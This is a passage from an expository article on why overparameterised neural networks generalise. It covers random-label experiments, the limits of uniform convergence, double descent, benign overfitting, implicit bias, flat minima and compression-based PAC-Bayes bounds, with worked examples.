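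They used two data sets: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained plain networks with one or three hidden layers and small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image. The table shows the networks' error rates without added regularisation.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | True labels: training | True labels: held-out | Random labels: training | Random labels: held-out |
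|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Every network fit the random labels almost perfectly but did no better on held-out images than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fit 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the task. Its held-out accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

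The networks also fit CIFAR-10 labels when Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image or replaced the images with random noise. The networks began to fit noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

In another set of runs, each label had only some probability of being replaced by a random class. The networks reached zero training error at every level of corruption, but held-out error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, the networks learned the real pattern from the remaining correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

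In the paper's construction, a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ features. The network projects each input onto a line, which puts the inputs in order. The first hidden neuron switches on just before the first input, the second between the first and second inputs, and so on. The first neuron's output weight can be set to give the first input its label. The second neuron has no effect on the first input, so its output weight can then be set to give the second input its label, and the same step works for the rest. For CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes about 102,000 weights. All the networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

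### Regularisation on and off

One classical reply is that regularisation keeps large networks simple. Regularisation is any change to training meant to reduce overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds: data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero during training.

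Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout can all help. On ImageNet with true labels, the held-out error was 22.2% with all three and 40.2% with none. Data augmentation alone accounted for most of the difference, lowering the error to 27.1%. On CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together lowered Inception's held-out error from 14.3% to 11.0%. But most of the network's ability to generalise on ImageNet doesn't depend on these methods, since it classified about 60% of held-out images correctly without any of them, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

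Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fit 91.2% of the random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when weight decay was on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

### What the experiment refutes

A uniform bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must hold for random labels as well as true ones, because random labels also come from a distribution, one in which image and label are independent. Inception's gap was about 90 points on random labels and 14 on the true labels. No valid bound of this kind can therefore be much below 90 points for this network and sample size, even when the labels are true. A better proof can't lower this limit, because the class contains networks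 with a 90-point gap and ordinary training finds them.

The same reasoning applies to uniform stability, which measures the most the loss can change when one training example is replaced with another. It is a property of the training method and doesn't depend on how the labels relate to the images, so it is the same for both runs.

The random-label experiment doesn't contradict the capacity theorems, which prove that low capacity guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but not that high capacity causes a large one. It also doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the particular labels or on properties of the trained network, such as its margins (how far each correct answer's score exceeds the others). And it doesn't show that a network trained on true labels memorises them as it memorises random ones.

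Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a further obstacle when the true labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it trains on. A bound that shrinks to zero with more data therefore can't apply to networks that fit noisy labels perfectly, even if they predict almost as well as possible.

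### Can a smaller class rescue uniform convergence?

After these experiments, many researchers tried to confine the bound to the networks that training finds on real data, typically by measuring how large the weights were or how far they had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, using one example per step. Each tenfold increase in examples cut the held-out error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. With more examples, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the bounds grow with that distance. The problem was less severe when each step used a larger batch.

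Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could give an informative uniform bound. They considered the smallest useful class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples from the data distribution. In the example they constructed, every classifier in this class predicts almost perfectly, yet the uniform bound is still close to 1.

Each input in the example has a few features that determine its label, +1 or −1, and a very large number of noise features. Training is a single gradient step from zero, which multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results. An input's score is the classifier's output multiplied by the label, so a positive score means the classifier is right. The real features contribute 4 to every score. On a training input, the noise features add about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's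 own noise. On a new input, their contribution is random and averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1 if there are 1,000 noise features per training input. New inputs therefore score about 4, give or take 1, and the classifier almost never gets one wrong.

If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and change nothing else, the scores become about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the same classifier gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original. Uniform convergence requires each classifier in the class to have similar training and expected error on practically every sample, including this one, but here the training error is 100% and the expected error is almost 0%.

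Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Held-out error was low and fell with more data. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified every moved point.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that learning from a class requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning successfully on every distribution, while the puzzle is why one training method succeeds on one distribution.

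Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't cover gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, and that it applies only to two-sided bounds. These bounds limit how far a classifier's error on a sample can be above or below its expected error. In the example, the error on the reversed sample is far above the expected error, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rule out a high expected error. A purely one-sided bound could avoid the problem, but existing techniques bound both sides, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to change that.

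Uniform convergence can also explain part of why the classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's example generalizes. If we delete the noise weights, the remaining classifier has so few parameters that a classical bound applies to it. The original classifier gives the same answer on nearly every new input, so it must predict well too. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound on the simplified classifier doesn't fully explain the original. Here, the bound and the agreement between the two classifiers together do explain it, but showing that they agree requires knowing which weights are noise. For deep networks, they only conjecture a similar split between a simple overall pattern and small irregularities around the training examples.

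### Double descent

Once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, making it larger often reduces its held-out error, although the U-shaped curve implies that the error should only rise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As capacity grows, held-out error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit all the training examples, and then falls again. They called this curve double descent and found it in random forests, which average many decision trees, as well as in neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites relevant papers going back to 1989.

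Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended the idea to modern deep networks in 2019. Their measure of capacity, as Lafon and Thomas describe it, is effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It depends on training length and regularisation as well as network size. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesised that held-out error can peak when this number is close to the number of training examples, so changing any of these three factors could move a network across the peak.

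Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels wrong. Held-out error rose and then fell again as the networks got wider. The error could also rise and then fall during a single training run, because a large network can fit more examples after more epochs.

The third way to cross the peak is to change the amount of data. Adding examples moves the threshold towards larger models, so a network that was past the peak may now be at it. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a medium-sized model can then do worse than an identical one trained for the same number of epochs on less data. The peak was most prominent with added label noise and less pronounced with early stopping.

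At the threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit every training example, very few solutions do so, and fitting each wrong label distorts the function the model learns. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training may find a less distorted function.

### A worked example of double descent

Linear regression shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $p$ isotropic features, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The labels are a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the signal strength $r^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights. When $p$ is greater than $n$, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples exactly. Least-norm regression uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the same solution.

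Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive the excess error for large $n$ and $p$, where $\gamma = p/n$ is the number of parameters per example:

$$\text{excess} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

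Below the threshold, the excess error is all variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. In the table, noise variance and signal strength are both 1. The last column gives the excess error under ridge regression with the best possible penalty, and this error equals $(\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1)/(2\gamma)$ at those values.

| Parameters per example | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error with best ridge penalty |
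|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The excess error rises steeply as the number of parameters approaches the number of training examples, then falls as more parameters are added. This fall comes entirely from falling variance, since the bias keeps rising. When the two numbers are close, the model needs very large weights to fit the noise. With more features, it can spread the same fit over many small weights.

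A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts zero also has an excess error of 1.0, because it misses the entire signal. So the model with ten parameters per example does no better than predicting zero, even though its error is a tenth of what it was at the peak. Its squared weights add up to only 0.21, compared with 1 for the true weights, and this sum shrinks towards zero as the number of parameters grows. The second descent here comes mostly from the predictions moving back towards zero. When the signal is no stronger than the noise, least-norm regression past the threshold does not beat the zero model at any size.

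A stronger signal helps, but not enough to make the larger model best. With a signal strength of 5, the lowest excess error past the threshold is about 3.5, at 1.8 parameters per example. This is lower than the excess error of 5 from always predicting zero, but higher than the 1.0 from a model with 0.5 parameters per example.

The rows can also describe one problem with a fixed number of features and a growing sample. With 1,000 features, the excess error is 1.5 with 500 examples, rises to 9.0 with about 1,111, and falls to 1.0 with 2,000. Adding data therefore makes the predictions worse before it improves them. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of double descent.

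The last column has no peak, and its error is lower than without a penalty in every row. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best ridge penalty gives lower error than least-norm regression at every ratio of parameters to examples in this isotropic model. The peak therefore comes from fitting noisy labels exactly, and a model with that many parameters can avoid it.

The excess error also depends on the starting weights. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) analyse the same model with arbitrary starting weights. Past the threshold, the examples don't constrain every direction, and training leaves the weights where they started in the unconstrained directions. If the starting weights are random and have the same variance as the true ones, the excess error at ten parameters per example is 1.9 instead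 of 1.0, nearly twice the error of the zero model.

### When larger models really are better

A second descent shows only that error fell from its peak. Larger models are better only if their error also falls below that of the best smaller model, which can happen even in linear regression. Hastie and colleagues consider features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, which also determine the label, so each extra feature provides more information about those variables. In natural settings of this model, error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest when there are very many parameters per example. Error can also be lowest past the threshold when smaller models leave out features that matter, but in that case adding too many parameters eventually raises it again.

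Neural networks may be closer to these cases, since real images have a lot of structure. But most double descent plots show the parameter count on the horizontal axis, and its use as a measure of capacity is disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues report an analysis of several simpler methods by Curth and colleagues, in which the curve returns to the classical U when plotted against the effective number of parameters. That analysis doesn't cover deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent isn't a mystery specific to deep learning, since linear models show it too. It suggests that larger models past the threshold can be more compressible, and that a bound that weights solutions by simplicity can take this into account.

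Researchers also disagree about how common the curve is. Li and Goldenfeld describe double descent as universal across architectures and tasks when training reuses a finite data set. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because regularisation and early stopping remove it. The two positions are compatible if the peak mainly affects models that train for a long time on the same noisy examples with little regularisation.

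## Why networks that fit their data perfectly can still predict well

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit them in a vast number of ways, many of which are useless for predicting new data. It is easy to produce a useless fit by training a large enough network on both hospital A's training X-rays and a second batch with deliberately wrong labels until it fits both. The network then has zero error on the original training images but has also learned to get other images wrong. Training on the original images alone could in principle end at the same weights, but in practice it ends at weights that predict new images much better.

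All these solutions fit the original images equally well, so the explanation must lie in the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution to another that fits the data just as well. Noisy labels add a further puzzle, because one would expect a network that fits wrong labels to predict badly. Linear regression shows how a model can fit wrong labels with little harm to its predictions.

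### Fitting noise where it does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when least-norm regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. In the isotropic model of the previous section, all directions matter equally to the predictions, so fitting noise does the same harm in every direction. The harm is much smaller if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very slightly in a great many others.

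Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples whose labels contain noise with variance 1. The inputs have one strong direction, with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 10,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.001 and a true weight of 0. Each training input has its own random combination of weak features, nearly uncorrelated with any other input's. The model can therefore correct its prediction on one example by adding a small multiple of that example's weak features to its weights. This changes the prediction on any other input, old or new, by only about 1% as much. A hundred such corrections with random signs together change the prediction on a new input by about 10% of the size of one correction, which adds a squared error of about 1% of the noise variance.

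The table gives the excess error of the least-norm solution in this example and in two variations. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.

| Weak directions | Variance of each | Error from the strong direction | Error from the weak directions | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

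With only 200 weak directions, the corrections for different examples interfere with one another and with new predictions. The last row has plenty of weak directions, but their total variance is so large that the model uses them to fit the real pattern as well as the noise. The weight in the strong direction is about 0.09 instead of 1.

Bartlett and colleagues turn these two requirements into a theorem. Put the variances in descending order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the first $k$:

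$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are just the number of remaining directions. If a few of the variances dominate, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. This number separates the strong directions from the weak ones. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

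$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the expected error, and no less than that. In the first row of the table, $k^*$ is 1 and $R_{k^*}$ is 10,000, which gives 0.01 + 0.01. To preserve the real pattern, $r_0$ must also be small compared with $n$. It is 11 in the first row and 1,001 in the last.

These conditions are hard to satisfy if the problem stays fixed while the data grow. If there are infinitely many directions and the $k$-th has variance proportional to $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, the excess error vanishes only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, which means the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. Adding the same small variance to every direction is then enough, even if the variances would otherwise fall very quickly.

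The classical tools can handle this case. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) considers all weight vectors no longer than the least-norm solution, which is the shortest vector that fits the data exactly, and uses this set to bound that solution's error. Under similar conditions on the variances, the bound shrinks to the noise variance.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

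Fitting noise usually does more harm in neural networks. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how their expected error behaves as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, approaches that of random guessing. It is tempered if the error settles between these extremes.

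One-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, is a tempered method. Suppose two classes are easy to tell apart, but 10% of the $n$ training labels are wrong. A new input then gets the wrong label about 10% of the time, however large $n$ is, because the proportion of wrong labels stays the same. If the method instead takes a vote among the $k$ nearest examples, and $k$ grows like $\ln n$, the correct labels outvote the wrong ones and these errors disappear as $n$ grows. However, the method then no longer fits every training label. Fitting a polynomial through every point is catastrophic, because the polynomial swings further between the points as more are added.

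Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. They trained it to a perfect fit on data sets of increasing size. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not remove the increase. In a similar experiment on MNIST digits, the same architecture showed tempered behavior when trained to a perfect fit and benign behavior after a single epoch. So these networks predict fairly well despite fitting the noise, but they would predict better if training stopped before they fit it.

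These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues, because most proofs of benign overfitting assume more input dimensions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues keep the dimension fixed while the data grow, as when someone collects more photographs of the same size. They also analyse kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and usually infinite set of features of the input. If the variances of those features fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, the excess error approaches $\alpha - 1$ times the noise variance as the data grow. This limit is close to zero only when $\alpha$ is close to 1, the same narrow boundary as in linear regression. For kernels that approximate very wide ReLU networks, the excess error is roughly inversely proportional to the input dimension, which helps explain why overfitting on high-dimensional inputs such as images can look almost benign.

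### Small weights and large margins

As the previous section noted, gradient descent from zero in linear regression ends at the least-norm solution, although the training objective doesn't require it. Researchers call this kind of effect implicit bias. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span, and training ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

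When a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy, its weights keep growing even after it labels every training example correctly, but their direction converges. An example's margin is its label (+1 or −1) times the classifier's output, and when the margin is large, the loss is about $e^{-\text{margin}}$. An example with a margin of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence on the gradient as one with a margin of 20, so training keeps turning the weights in whatever direction raises the smallest margins.

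Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reviews the proofs. For linear classifiers and data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent converges to the direction that solves

$$\min_w \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

This direction gives the largest possible minimum margin for weights of a given size, and standard bounds guarantee that linear classifiers with large margins generalise well. The distance to this direction shrinks only like $1/\ln T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. But the classifier can predict well long before it converges, because most examples already have a large enough margin.

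For deep networks the theory is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. A ReLU network without skip connections is homogeneous if it has no bias terms beyond the first layer. If training reaches a low enough loss, the weights of such a network converge in direction to a point that satisfies necessary conditions for the largest margin, but that point may not be a local optimum. In 2022 Vardi described the implicit bias of networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, as poorly understood. In regression, no exact rule of the form "gradient descent minimises this quantity" exists even for a single ReLU neuron, although the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

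The bias also depends on how the network represents a function. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 2. Linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero finds the weights (0.4, 0.8), which have the smallest sum of squares. A network in which each weight is the difference between the squares of two other parameters can express the same linear functions. If those parameters start very small, gradient descent finds the weights (0, 1), which have the smallest sum of absolute values. For a new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0. Training favors small weights in both models, but by different measures of size, and which model predicts better depends on the problem.

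Implicit bias also cannot fully explain good prediction, even within a single architecture. Gradient descent favours large margins on random labels too, and the resulting network predicts new labels no better than chance. The bias helps only if the true labels can be fitted with larger margins or smaller weights than most wrong solutions require, and that depends on the data.

### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flat minima might generalise better because the loss on new examples is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift hardly raises the loss at a flat minimum. Nitish Keskar and colleagues brought this idea to wide attention in 2016, when they found that training with large batches tended to end in sharper minima and gave worse held-out accuracy than training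 with small batches.

Training avoids very sharp minima because gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ overshoots and moves away from any minimum where the largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. A larger learning rate therefore rules out more sharp minima. Small batches also push training towards flat minima.

Flatness depends on the weights and not just on the function they compute, which is a problem for the flat-minima account. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $b$, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by $a$. On one training example with input 1 and label 1, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$ give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. But the largest curvature is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle only where the largest curvature is below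 about 20, so it can settle at the first setting but not at the second. It is therefore biased towards the flatter setting, but this bias doesn't affect the predictions. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, still lists this dependence on the choice of parameters as a critical limitation of the flat-minima account.

Flatness is at most one of several signs of a good solution, and large comparisons have given mixed results. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks in 2019, and some measures based on flatness were among the best predictors of the generalisation gap. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues studied sharpness measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling, mostly on transformers, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning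 rate, which can go with better or worse generalisation depending on the task.

### Preferences that developers add

Developers can also deliberately steer training toward certain kinds of solution. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, which Zhang and colleagues switched on and off, each favour a different kind.

Among functions that fit about equally well, weight decay favours one with small weights. Dropout penalises reliance on a few features. In a linear model that drops each feature with probability $q$ and scales up the rest to compensate, dropout adds on average

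$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

to the squared error on each example. Suppose four features always have the same value, 1, and $q$ is one half. A model that puts a weight of 1 on one of them pays a penalty of 1. A model that puts a weight of 0.25 on each makes the same predictions without dropout but pays only 0.25.

Data augmentation adds knowledge about the task. Training on shifted copies of a photograph teaches the network that a small shift doesn't change what the photograph shows. Augmentation does harm when the added knowledge is wrong. Mirroring a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, and turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

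In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson calls all such preferences soft inductive biases, because they rank solutions without ruling any out. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of $2^j w_j^2$ on the coefficient of $x^j$. For the same coefficient, the penalty is 1,024 times as large on $x^{10}$ as on the constant term, so the model uses high powers only when lower ones can't fit the data. It fits simple patterns with smooth curves, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. A polynomial of degree 15 with a similar penalty did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 on three test problems, for every amount of data tried. A model can therefore have a very large capacity and still favour simple functions.

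### A bound for the network that training finds

The bound for a finite class treats all classifiers alike, and for a network with a million parameters it gave a useless limit of 15 on the gap. A small change to the proof removes the dependence on the size of the class. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The original proof divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the classifiers. The new proof gives each one the share $\delta P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

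$$R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

(In $R_P$, $P$ still stands for the data distribution.) With equal weights, $P(h) = 1/|H|$ and the bound reduces to the earlier one. With unequal weights, classifiers given a high weight in advance get a tighter guarantee, regardless of how many other classifiers there are.

A compression scheme provides one such prior. If a fixed decoding program can reconstruct a network from a file of $C$ bits, give the network a weight of about $2^{-C}$, so that $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $0.69\,C$. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most

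$$\sqrt{\frac{6{,}931 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.26$$

This limit holds however many parameters the network had before compression, and it is informative but not tight. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points, the network would have to compress to about 356 bits, or 45 bytes.

The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which a bound based only on the class of networks can't do. A network that fits its training labels can reproduce them from the training images. To fit 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the compressed network must therefore take up about 166,000 bits, and the bound exceeds 1. A network trained on the true labels may compress much further, which would make the bound smaller.

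PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a distribution $Q$ over networks. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior $P$. Flatness helps in these bounds because weights that can be rounded more coarsely without hurting the fit take fewer bits to describe. Storing a weight between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes about 10 bits, but storing it to within 0.1 takes only 3.3. If a million weights can be rounded this coarsely, the description shrinks by nearly 7 million bits. Rescaling the layers can't create a spurious advantage as long as the prior and $Q$ are rescaled in the same way.

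Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues used compression to show, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Some compression bounds apply to the compressed network instead of the original, but Wilson notes that the two often perform almost equally well. Larger networks can get tighter bounds because they compress further, but Wilson says it is an open question why they do.

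A newer approach measures a network's complexity from its internal features. In the bound from Li and Xu's *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), each layer contributes the sum of its input and output widths, multiplied by the number of directions its input features use. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs whose input features use 10 directions contributes 20,000, although it has a million weights. In their experiments, the measure fell as networks grew. Their general theorem still involves the unknown data distribution, and a version that needs only the training sample depends on a condition that they leave as an open problem.

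### Bounds for language models

The gap is harder to bound for language models for two reasons. Their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The words in a document also depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. One could treat whole documents as the examples, but then $n$ is much smaller. For a model with a billion parameters that compresses to 4 bits per parameter, a billion documents give a bound of about 1.2 times the range of the loss, which is useless. If each of a trillion words could be counted as an example, the bound would be about 0.04 times the range.

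Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues, and Finzi and colleagues, have since adapted the bounds to deal with both problems. They obtained non-vacuous guarantees for language models with billions of parameters, and the more recent guarantees don't require restricting the weights to a smaller space. A non-vacuous guarantee only has to be better than what is trivially true, but it is still notable that any hold for models so large. Wilson adds that recent bounds are consistent with the observed rate at which language models improve with size and data.

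### What the bound cannot explain

The prior-based bound can be very loose for networks that fit noisy labels. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A network that fits every label must encode which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The number of bits then grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound stays at or above 0.40 however much data there are. If overfitting is benign in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues, the true error approaches 10%, far below the lowest value this bound can reach.

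Wilson nevertheless writes that PAC-Bayes and related bounds characterise benign overfitting. He uses the term more broadly, for a model's ability to fit pure noise and yet generalise well on structured data. The bound explains that combination, because the same architecture can produce a compressible network on one data set and an incompressible one on another. It does not explain how a network that has fit wrong labels can still predict near-optimally. The analysis of weak directions is more informative about that case, at least in linear regression.

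Another open issue is how much gradient descent contributes to good generalisation. Vardi writes that most solutions that fit the training data generalise badly, so gradient descent must favour the ones that generalise well. Wilson holds that the good solutions take up far more of the space of weights, so almost any method would find one, and cites a 2022 experiment by Chiang and colleagues as evidence. They drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and found that it generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. Vardi's and Wilson's claims are compatible if bad solutions are more numerous but each takes up less of the space of weights.

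This experiment fits the PAC-Bayes framework, with the distribution that the random networks are drawn from as the prior. If one random network in a billion fits the data, the complexity term in the bound is about 30 bits. A term of 10,000 bits would mean about $10^{3010}$ guesses, so guessing is possible only on small problems. Wilson also cites work in which gradient descent on the full data set did nearly as well as the stochastic version on large networks. This shows that the randomness of small batches isn't essential, but it doesn't settle how much gradient descent itself contributes.

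### Does simplicity explain good prediction?

Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He argues that a flexible model with a soft preference for simple functions will generalise whenever a simple function fits the data, and that decades-old bounds prove this. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree. They note that classical theorems connect a small generalisation gap to the capacity of a *class* of functions, and they know of no theorem that connects good prediction to the simplicity of a single function, which the newer accounts rely on. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the problem look like an application of Occam's razor.

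The bound with $P(h)$ looks like such a theorem, since it applies to individual networks and gives simple ones a better guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it is tight only if the networks that fit the data have a high prior weight, so the connection to good prediction depends on the choice of prior. An example supports them. If we pick an extremely complicated classifier before seeing any data and give it half of the prior weight, then with 50,000 examples the bound limits its gap to 0.6 percentage points, far less than for the network that compresses to 10,000 bits. The classifier gets this better guarantee because we gave it a high weight in advance, even though it is not simple.

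The choice of language matters for the same reason. A function with a short description in one programming language may have a long one in another. Wilson answers that a program to translate between the two takes up at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This answer works well for language models but poorly for CIFAR-10, where a one-kilobyte translator would raise the description from 10,000 bits to 18,000 and the bound from 0.26 to 0.35. A ten-kilobyte translator would raise the bound to about 0.79.

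Still, the contrast with classical theory is less sharp than Sterkenburg and colleagues make it. They point out that a class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated functions, so the classical theorems don't reward simplicity in individual functions either. The classical bound for a finite class is the new bound with equal weights. Both bounds limit the gap without any assumption about which functions are true, but in both cases a low expected error also requires a good fit from a function the analyst favoured in advance, either a member of the chosen class or a classifier with a high prior weight.

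The prior needs a justification for some uses of the bound, but not for certifying a particular network. If a network has 1% training error and compresses to 10,000 bits under a scheme fixed beforehand, its expected error is at most about 27%, with 95% confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from, provided they are drawn independently. A badly chosen prior would have made this limit looser but not false. Wilson is right that old theory is enough for this purpose.

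The bound takes it as given that a compressible function fits the data, so it doesn't explain why training produced such a network. Wilson's explanation is that networks and real-world data are both biased towards functions with short descriptions. The claim about data is empirical, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that no theorem establishes it. They consider three ways to support it. The first is to assume that the world as a whole is simple, but this is too general to explain much. The second is to point to the people who select, label and standardise data, and who may unintentionally leave simple patterns in it. The third is to look for the structure that makes a particular bias work in a particular domain.

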